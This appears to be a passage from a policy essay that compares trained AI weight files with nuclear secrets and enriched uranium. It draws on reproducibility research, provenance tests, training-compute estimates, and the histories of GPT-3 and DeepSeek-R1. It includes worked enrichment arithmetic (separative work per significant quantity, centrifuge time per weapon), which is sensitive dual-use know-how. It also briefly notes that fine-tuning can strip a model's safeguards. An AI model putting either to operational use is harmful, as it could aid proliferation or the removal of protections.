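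Larger models trained from different random seeds may agree with each other more than smaller ones do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the next-token probabilities p and q of two models differ, using the sum over tokens of p·log(p/q). Early in training the models agreed closely, because all had learned little more than how common each word is. They moved apart when they began to use context, even though each was getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, and more on words like "the" than on nouns and verbs.

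The general organisation of a network also seems fairly predictable. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes an "astonishing degree of universality" in large-scale structure across four seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared which layers resembled which in runs with three different seeds, and found that the patterns had a correlation above 0.99. So an outsider might correctly guess a good deal about how a withheld model is organised, but this wouldn't give them its weights.

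These experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3. The trend towards agreement in larger models suggests that repeated frontier runs would get similar scores. But frontier training also has long later stages that reward good answers, and the seed experiments above mostly cover the first stage.

### Weights that people can derive or regenerate

Anyone with a pencil can write down a tiny network. Suppose it must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Let step(z) be 1 when z is positive and 0 when it isn't. Then this works:

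output = step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

Reasoning leads to working weights here because the task has a short, exact definition, but it doesn't lead to one particular file. We could replace 0.5 with any number between 0 and 1, or 1.5 with any number between 1 and 2. A few simple models do behave like the critical mass. Summers and Dinneen note that training a single-layer linear model leads to a global minimum of the loss, and in their tests, slightly changing one starting weight did not change where training ended. Language models have many layers, and nobody has a short definition of what they should do, the nearest thing being the training text itself.

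A harder case is an identical rerun. Suppose a developer leaks everything about a training run, including the code, the data in order, the random seed, and exactly how the hardware rounds numbers. A stranger with enough compute who repeats every operation should get the same file down to the last bit, because training is then a deterministic calculation.

Training can be made exactly reproducible in practice. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can reproduce any step exactly on different kinds of processor. They had to fix the order of every sum, make all the hardware round in the same way, and make each random number depend only on the seed and its position in a list. They also made the order of the data independent of how many machines were running. An auditor can check a single step on an ordinary computer, and if every step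 is correct, the final file is too.

The run took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia processors, and the software was about five times slower than ordinary, well-optimised training software. Exact repetition on one fixed system may slow training much less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic training routines, mainly to help find faults, with minimal loss of speed. However, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

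A physicist can work out a critical mass starting from uranium, which anyone can measure, but the stranger can work out the weights only by starting from the developer's arbitrary choices. The only way to learn those is to be told, to steal them or to guess. Some are easy to guess, since programmers often use 0 or 42 as a seed, but nobody could guess the exact order of trillions of tokens. Getting them nearly right doesn't help, because a nearly identical run produces a different file. Someone with that much compute would also have little reason to want the exact file, since a different one would usually be about as good.

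The last hard case is a company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it a little further on its own data, and keeps the result secret. Outsiders already have most of what went into the file. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were far less sensitive to small disturbances than networks starting from random values, although for some language models longer pre-training made further training less stable. D'Amour and colleagues trained thirty image classifiers further from one shared starting point, and the classifiers scored 86.2 per cent with a spread of only 0.09 points.

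Small adjustments to language models can be less predictable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores varied between runs by about twice the uncertainty from the choice of questions. An outsider who knew the company's data and method could therefore get a similar model cheaply but might need several attempts to match a good one. The secret is mostly the data and the small adjustment, since the original weights are public.

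### What kind of secret a weight file is

A person could know every step Anthropic took to build Claude Opus 5.5, and understand why each one works, without having the model. Like a password, the weights are an arbitrary string that nobody can deduce from general knowledge, and anyone who copies them has the whole secret. Unlike a password, they are not the only string that would work, since many different weight files would do Claude's work about as well.

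Since separate runs don't arrive at the same numbers, a copied file carries evidence of where it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random values. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests found every pair that had a common origin. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that use the order of the training documents to judge whether one model was trained independently of another. A company could therefore probably show that weights found elsewhere were its own. A government could not show that a rival had copied its figure for a critical mass, because a rival who calculated it independently would get the same number.

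Nobody will arrive at a weight file by reasoning alone, the way a private citizen might arrive at a born-secret idea. If a developer keeps every copy safe, the file itself stays secret.

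## Trained weights as stored compute: the comparison with enriched uranium

Trained weights can't be worked out by reasoning alone, but a company with a good training recipe can produce similar ones by running thousands of expensive machines for months. States produce enriched uranium in much the same way, so people who worry about weights often compare them with the material in a nuclear bomb. The comparison is useful for estimating what someone gains by obtaining the weights, but much less useful for deciding how to stop them from spreading.

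### Why the material is the hard part

Dobson and Selden designed a bomb in the Nth Country Experiment without having to obtain any plutonium. Phillips, the Princeton student, concluded from his own design that "almost any intelligent person could" design one (quoted in Zhang and Henderson). But a state that wants a working bomb also needs several kilograms of a material that hardly anyone will sell it.

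Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. The two are almost identical chemically, so a plant must separate them by mass, which differs by a little over one per cent. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026) describes the usual method, in which operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle with slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators chain hundreds or thousands together, and each passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

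The other bomb material, plutonium, requires a reactor and a separate plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel.

Iran is a recent example of how much harder it is to produce the enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon than to build the weapon from it. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges and had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades. Holdren cites estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to make weapons once it had the material.

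### Measuring the work in a kilogram of uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in F kilograms of feed, such as natural uranium, and puts out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, called tails. Let f, p and t be the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·t, which together give

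F = P · (p − t) / (f − t)

The work depends on a value function, where ln is the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out, minus the value of what went in:

S = P·V(p) + W·V(t) − F·V(f)

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that engineers care about S because, in an ideal chain, it is proportional to the total flow of material, and therefore to the energy and equipment the plant needs.

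Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kilograms of feed and produces 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so

S = 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

The operator can save uranium by stripping the tails further. Leaving 0.2 per cent instead of 0.3 reduces the feed to 176 kilograms but raises the work to 227 SWU.

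The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out a bomb, and uses it to decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. Producing that much takes about 5,400 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram. Some critics think the threshold is far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight, which would reduce the work to less than 700 SWU.

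Most of this work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and the plant must remove nearly all of them. At 5 per cent, the usual level for reactor fuel, 19 remain, and at 60 per cent there are only two for every three atoms of uranium-235. Holdren calculates that 71 per cent of the work of enriching uranium to 93 per cent is done by the time it reaches the reactor-fuel level.

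Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 per cent has taken about 125 SWU to produce. A plant needs about 41.7 kilograms of it to make one significant quantity at 90 per cent. That material already represents about 5,230 SWU, nearly 98 per cent of the total work, and the plant has to add only another 126. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* points out that 41.7 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium is a significant quantity even without further enrichment, because it would suffice for a relatively compact explosive.

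Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gets 99 per cent instead. He estimates that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium took about 55,330 SWU and that taking it all to 90 per cent would need only 564 more. The formula gives 564 if the plant leaves 20 per cent uranium-235 in the tails. This wastes valuable material, but a country in a hurry might well accept that, and Iran would still have enough for nine weapons. One chain of 175 of its IR-6 centrifuges, which Goldston rates at 912 SWU a year, would need 25 days per weapon, compared with nearly six years starting from natural uranium.

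### What the holder of a weight file is spared

A weight file also saves its holder from repeating the work of training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In the summer of 2026, Epoch still listed this as the largest known training run, though companies often keep the figures private. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that some 2026 models used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

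Suppose a group wants to repeat the Grok 4 run on 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that xAI used. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at sixteen-bit precision. Real training reaches only some fraction u of that speed, called the utilisation, because chips wait for data and for each other. So

time = 5 × 10²⁶ / (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × u) seconds ≈ 1.6 years / u

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips. At 35 per cent, the group would need 4.6 years.

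Epoch AI's own estimate is lower, at 246 million H100-hours for the Grok 4 run, or 2.8 years on 10,000 chips. Together with Epoch AI's FLOP estimate, this implies 57 per cent utilisation, which is high. This may be because xAI did some of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, or because one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI based both on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

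| Utilisation | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the theoretical limit) | 1.6 years | 59 days |
| 57% (implied by Epoch AI's estimates) | 2.8 years | about 100 days |
| 35% | 4.6 years | 167 days |
| 15% | 10.7 years | 390 days |

Anyone who obtains the file skips all of this. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's takes about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection.

Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million, but companies usually spend much more on developing a model than on its final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If xAI spent in the same proportion as OpenAI, the research behind Grok 4 cost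 about ten times as much as the final run. A rival who already knew the recipe could skip most of that extra spending. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of both the research and the final run for this model, but doesn't learn which experiments failed, so the theft helps much less with training the next one.

Trained weights store compute only in a loose sense, because training compute measures the arithmetic a developer used, while separative work measures the enrichment a plant has achieved. Holdren explains that separative work depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 and not on the technology. An inefficient plant uses more electricity, but it still has to perform 193 SWU per kilogram. If a rival with better methods trains an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, its weights "store" half as much compute but are just as useful. Training compute is therefore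 more like the plant's electricity use than its separative work, and nobody has a unit for a model's abilities that works as well as the SWU does for uranium.

An open-weight model resembles 60 per cent uranium, because whoever downloads it starts with most of the work done. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that a little further training is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. But a state with 60 per cent uranium can calculate that 126 more SWU will get it to a significant quantity at 90 per cent, whereas a company that adds two per cent more compute to an open-weight model can't be sure it will match the best closed one.

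Training a large model can also take far more energy than enriching the uranium for a bomb. Modern centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching one significant quantity takes between 0.5 and 0.8 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, enough to enrich the uranium for roughly 400 to 600 bombs. At MIT's example price of $100 per SWU, the enrichment for one bomb would cost about half a million dollars. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce mainly because few states have enrichment plants, and those that do won't sell it to everyone who could afford it.

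### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, developed a formal account of stored computation in the 1980s. In a passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints, he suggested that a message's value lies in the work "which its receiver is saved from having to repeat". An almanac of the moon's positions for the next century contains little that isn't already in the laws of motion and a few measurements, but it saves its owner from doing the calculations. Standard measures of information don't capture this value, because a record of a million coin tosses contains a great deal of information and is worth nothing.

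Bennett named the quantity logical depth. It is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. The definition uses the shortest program because that program is the most plausible explanation of how the object came about. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) gives the exact version. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits.

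A million zeros are shallow because a very short program can print them at once. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because the shortest program for it contains the whole record and prints it. The first billion digits of pi are deeper, because the short program for them has to do a lot of arithmetic.

A weight file might technically count as shallow under the definition, though it looks like a clear case of a deep object. The training data may take up more space than the weights. If the rumours of more than ten terabytes were right, GPT-4's training data took up several times as much space as Kimi K3's weight file, though K3 is probably the larger model. A program that contained the weights and printed them, which is fast, could then be shorter than one that contained all the data and trained a model on it.

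Bennett's notion of relative depth fits better. One object is deep relative to another if every near-shortest program for getting from the second to the first runs slowly. If a rival has every detail needed to rerun a model's training exactly but lacks the compute, the shortest program that would give it the weights is an instruction to carry out the training, which for Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations. As far as anyone knows, a fast program would have to contain something close to the weights file itself, so the weights are deep relative to the training recipe. Nobody can prove that no shortcut exists, because, as Bennett notes, computer science has no tight lower bounds on how long such calculations must take.

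Bennett also proved what he calls a slow growth law, under which a fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability if the process involves chance. But a deep object can be brought in from outside. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium falls into a flask of sterile nutrient and enormously increases the organised complexity there, while its billions of descendants add very little. Likewise, the first stolen copy of a weight file saves the thief a whole training run, and further copies save no more computation.

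Even relative depth, however, is a property of one exact file, and any equivalent model would serve a thief just as well. The compute stored in a file is therefore worth only what its holder would otherwise have to spend to get a model that does the same work, which may be nothing if another company has published one.

### Where weights stop behaving like uranium

A bomb uses up its uranium, so the size of the stock matters. Goldston points out that if Iran successfully tested one weapon, the prospect of eight more would be a formidable deterrent. Someone with a weight file can make as many copies as they like, and the limit is the number of machines on which they can run them. Because weights can be copied, one careless or generous owner also matters much more. A state that gave away a tonne of weapons-grade uranium would supply about 36 significant quantities and then have none left to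 give. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, everyone with an internet connection and enough storage could download them.

Missing uranium leaves a gap between the real inventory and the stock in the account books, which the European Nuclear Society calls *material unaccounted for*. The IAEA also uses a detection time, the longest period that may pass between somebody diverting material and inspectors finding out.

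This system is far from perfect. In 1977 The New York Times reported that American plants could not account for 8,000 pounds of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Such gaps can result from measurement errors and residue in pipes, but they can also hide a theft. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) nevertheless judges the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Goldston is less comfortable about Iran, where inspectors have been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, making a hidden chain of centrifuges credible.

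A company whose weights have been copied still has every file it had before. It might notice the copying as it happens, since moving terabytes takes time and may leave traces in network records. It might recognise its model later if the thief publishes it or sells access to it. But if the thief leaves no trace and uses the model privately, the company cannot discover the theft by checking its inventory.

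Enriched uranium needs further work before it becomes a weapon. According to Goldston, the IAEA allows one to three weeks for converting highly enriched gas into finished metal parts, and the state still needs the rest of the bomb and a missile or aircraft to deliver it. Weights need no such conversion, only machines to run on, and running one copy takes far fewer machines than training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill about twenty of them, before counting the memory needed for the computation itself. That is one five-hundredth of the cluster in the Grok 4 example, and a thief could rent the chips instead of buying them. Running thousands of copies at once takes many more chips, so access to chips still limits how much a thief can do with the weights.

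Enriched uranium keeps its value for a very long time. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a bomb design still works even if others have better ones. Educated Guesswork's *One does not simply destroy a nuclear weapon* quotes a report that the United States usually takes its retired weapons apart and stores the parts, including the plutonium cores, which it can use to build new weapons.

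The numbers in a weight file don't decay either, but the compute used to produce them soon becomes easier to match. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimates that the largest site at the end of 2025 could supply the compute behind GPT-4 in less than a day and a half. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. Retraining also takes less compute as methods improve, so the compute that a weight file saves its holder is worth less each year.

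How much this matters depends on why someone wanted to withhold the weights. For a company that sells access to its model, the weights lose most of their value when rivals overtake it. A government might instead worry about a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen. GPT-4 can still do everything it could do in 2023, so a model that could help make a pathogen would stay about as dangerous as it was when new unless defences improved. A model's value for attacking software probably falls faster, because developers fix many of the flaws that an old model can find.

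### Whether chips or weights are the better counterpart

Many of the best-known comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern institutions more than weights. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the IAEA as an example for governing AI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent for AI. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* compares controls on AI exports to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates exports of nuclear technology.

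*Classified Frontier* (2026) applies the comparison to weights. It uses "viscous" for technologies that spread slowly, with nuclear weapons as the standard example, and argues that creating frontier weights is viscous too. Training runs cost billions of dollars in compute and require proprietary data and engineers with rare skills. This seems right about creating weights, but it doesn't apply to weights that already exist.

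Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons work like an export cartel, which needs to control something that nobody else can get without its members. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but they argue that AI has no equivalent input and that the closest is computing power. The supply of advanced chips depends heavily on TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, and on ASML, a Dutch company that builds the machines TSMC uses. But smugglers have already moved many advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.

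Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons are close to all-or-nothing, since even an old and crude one transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. This describes AI's economic and military uses well. It applies less well to the fixed dangers that lead governments to consider withholding weights, because there it matters a lot whether a model can do the dangerous thing at all.

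Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, and treat AI chips as the counterpart of enrichment. They think the nuclear case is easier, partly because nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses and AI does not. That line looks less clear given Holdren's arithmetic. Reactor fuel has already had 71 per cent of the enrichment work needed for weapons material, and the centrifuges that supply one large reactor could instead enrich the uranium for roughly 15 to 30 gun-type bombs a year. The line holds because countries agree to inspections and promise not to enrich further. So the lack of a natural boundary in AI is a weaker objection than they suggest, though the ease of copying remains a strong one.

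Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, because they do the work and can be reused to train many models. They are also physical objects that a government can count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing trade records in this way is much like searching for missing uranium, and no comparable method would work for weight files. But the result also supports Horowitz and Kahn, because if Epoch AI is right, the chips got through.

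Weights are more comparable to enriched uranium than chips are in what a thief gains, because they contain the results of training, but chips are the better comparison for what a government can restrict. Chip controls can slow down a group that wants to train its own model and limit how many copies of a stolen model it can run. They can do very little to stop a group that has the weights from running a single copy, which would take only about twenty rented chips.

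## Retraining an equivalent model from a published recipe

A group that has neither the weight file nor an open-weight equivalent has to train its own model. Developers publish a great deal about their methods, but most leave out the training data and many of the practice tasks, and using the rest takes thousands of chips and experienced engineers. People who doubt that withholding weights achieves much often argue that such a group could follow the published methods, and they are only partly right.

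### What developers publish and what they leave out

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the 1.6-trillion-weight model V4-Pro in enough detail for another team to rebuild the untrained network. The network has 61 layers, each with 384 specialised sub-networks, six of which process each token, and one more that processes every token. The paper also gives the learning rate, which peaks at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and ends at a tenth of that, and the largest batch size, 94.4 million tokens.

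Even these settings are slightly incomplete. V4-Flash, a smaller model, began training with dense attention, in which every token can draw on every earlier one, and switched after a trillion tokens to a method that needs less computation. DeepSeek says only that V4-Pro used dense attention for longer.

The training text is a bigger gap. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which it describes as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It says it filtered out automatically generated web pages and favoured scientific papers and technical reports. A competent team could use this description to collect similar text, but would have to make thousands of decisions about what to keep.

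Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, needs environments. An environment is a task with somewhere to attempt it and an automatic check on the result, such as a faulty program with tests that the repaired version must pass. DeepSeek published a common method for this stage, GRPO, in 2024. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt i gets a score relative to the others:

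Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the model gets four of sixteen attempts at a task right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If it gets all sixteen right or all sixteen wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that task. A team therefore needs a large supply of tasks that its own model solves some of the time, and the right tasks change as the model improves.

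Published reports describe the procedure in more detail than the tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from Nvidia, lists about fifteen kinds of task, including software engineering, search, office work and safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later model that practised on 64 computer tasks at a time, with 16 attempts at each and up to two hours per attempt. Nvidia first measured how hard each task was for that version of the model. DeepSeek names a few subject areas, such as mathematics and coding, and says its settings stayed close to those in its earlier papers.

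This gap may be narrowing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Xiaomi also released a curated set of environments with their automatic checks, and the software for training on them. Another team can now start from these instead of building its own, though it would still need tasks at the right difficulty for its model.

Developers seldom list the runs that went wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* is more open than most papers, and describes repeated sudden jumps in the loss during training. Going back to an earlier version of the weights helped only until the next jump. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the specialised sub-networks, made worse by the way the model chose among them. They fixed the problem by using slightly older weights to make that choice whenever a jump occurred, and by capping some of the values. DeepSeek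 says it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work. A team without them might have lost weeks finding its own, and would probably have hit other problems that nobody has written up.

### A release that includes the data

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Ai2 released everything it used to build them, including the training text, the code, the logs and the weights at intermediate stages. Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that anyone with the compute could retrain the models from scratch. The Decoder reports in *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* that the main dataset contains six trillion tokens, and that most companies that call their models open-source keep their data and training process private.

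| Part of the recipe | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | nearly complete | complete, with code |
| Training text | broad categories | the full dataset |
| Reinforcement learning | method and subject areas | method, tasks and code |
| Problems in training | sudden jumps in loss and two remedies | full logs |

But the complete recipe makes a much weaker model. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes about six operations per active weight per token:

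FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Training Olmo 3 on one pass through six trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro, with 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens, would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about fifty times the V4-Pro figure. The rule leaves out the later stages of training, so it overstates the gap with Grok 4, but probably not by enough to change the overall comparison.

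A member of the Olmo team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models need to compete on performance, not just reproduce models from six to twelve months earlier. Wolfe judges that Olmo 3 still lags behind the best frontier models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent and even smaller fully open model, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token.

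Ai2 may soon be able to train larger models. In October 2026, it released software for training large networks made of specialised sub-networks, the design that DeepSeek and Moonshot use. Chips remain a constraint, though. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI infrastructure, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of what the Grok 4 training run cost.

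Some published recipes start from another developer's weights. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Its developers released their own data and code, but they started from an open-weight model whose training data isn't fully available. Anyone can follow their recipe as long as the starting weights can still be downloaded. If developers stopped releasing such weights, recipes like this would be much less useful.

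### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 but withheld the weights. Ben Cottier studied what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on it, consulted about thirty experts and made case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose and about as good or better, and the other two were clearly worse.

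DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Meta produced the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B scored about two per cent worse than GPT-3 on average across fourteen tests, which just met Cottier's standard for an equally good model. Researchers had to ask Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval.

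But OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 around October 2019. Counting from then, withholding the weights protected GPT-3 for about 14 months against DeepMind and about 31 months against the researchers whom Meta approved.

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people who knew how to train models of this size. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million including experiments and failed attempts. He also thought a team could partly substitute money for skill. To copy GPT-3 with about $2 million to spend on compute, a team would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been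 enough.

Missing parts of the recipe mattered much less. Cottier's best guess is that a lack of public training code delayed OPT-175B by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group also trying to copy GPT-3, by two months. A lack of data delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. Publishing every setting would save a copier about eight per cent of its computing costs. These are rough estimates, and many of his ranges span a factor of ten. GPT-3 also needed no reinforcement-learning environments, so missing parts of a recipe probably cause longer delays today.

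DeepMind and Google already had the chips, staff and data to build something like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improved with size. GPT-3's publication demonstrated both, but its effect was limited. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have reached the same result in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

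Some developers used the same reasoning to publish late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays probably slowed others down, but he didn't calculate by how much. They presumably had the most effect on companies that could already afford to train such a model, since smaller groups would have lacked the chips anyway.

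The 23 months may overstate how hard GPT-3 was to copy if EleutherAI could have done it and chose not to. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recount in *EleutherAI* that the group formed in July 2020 to make a public replica of GPT-3. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and they relied on donated computing. Their largest model had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Phang and colleagues don't explain why the group stopped there.

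The evidence suggests a shortage of chips more than a change of mind. Sid Black, a lead developer of the 20-billion-weight model, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill and lacked only the compute. The objection is stronger for large companies. Cottier counted nine models comparable to GPT-3 that others had built before OPT-175B appeared, none of which had widely available weights. Their developers could probably have copied GPT-3 but preferred to make something new. So 23 months is a fair estimate of how long outside researchers waited for an equivalent, but it overestimates the time a rich laboratory would have needed to produce one.

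### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which customers could see only in summary. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

OpenAI didn't publish the recipe, but it gave a useful outline. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. It also published a few full chains of reasoning as examples.

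DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it published a paper on R1 and released the weights for anyone to download. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7.

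OpenAI's announcement of o1 must have helped DeepSeek. It showed that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it took, which would have justified spending a lot of compute on it. But it left out much of what a rival needed. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it couldn't make either work well at scale, but rewarding the final answer was enough.

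DeepSeek had also published GRPO seven months before o1 was announced. The R1 paper described an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the base version of its V3 model for correct answers in the right format, and the model's AIME score rose from about 16 per cent to 71. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In the same week as R1, Moonshot published a reasoning model trained by a similar method, also without tree search or a model to mark each step.

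DeepSeek most likely already had most of the method and learned from OpenAI's announcement where to concentrate. Ten weeks from announcement to preview is very short for a team starting from nothing. But Moonshot had seen the announcement too, so both companies' success doesn't show how long either would have taken without it. How much DeepSeek's models had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models also remains disputed.

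The R1 paper in turn gave others a partial recipe. It described the steps and the failed experiments, but DeepSeek didn't release the training data or code. Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Within days, researchers at Berkeley showed the basic effect in a three-billion-weight model, which learned to solve a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. Their model was nowhere near R1, and they had started from weights that another company had trained and released.

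### Who can use a recipe

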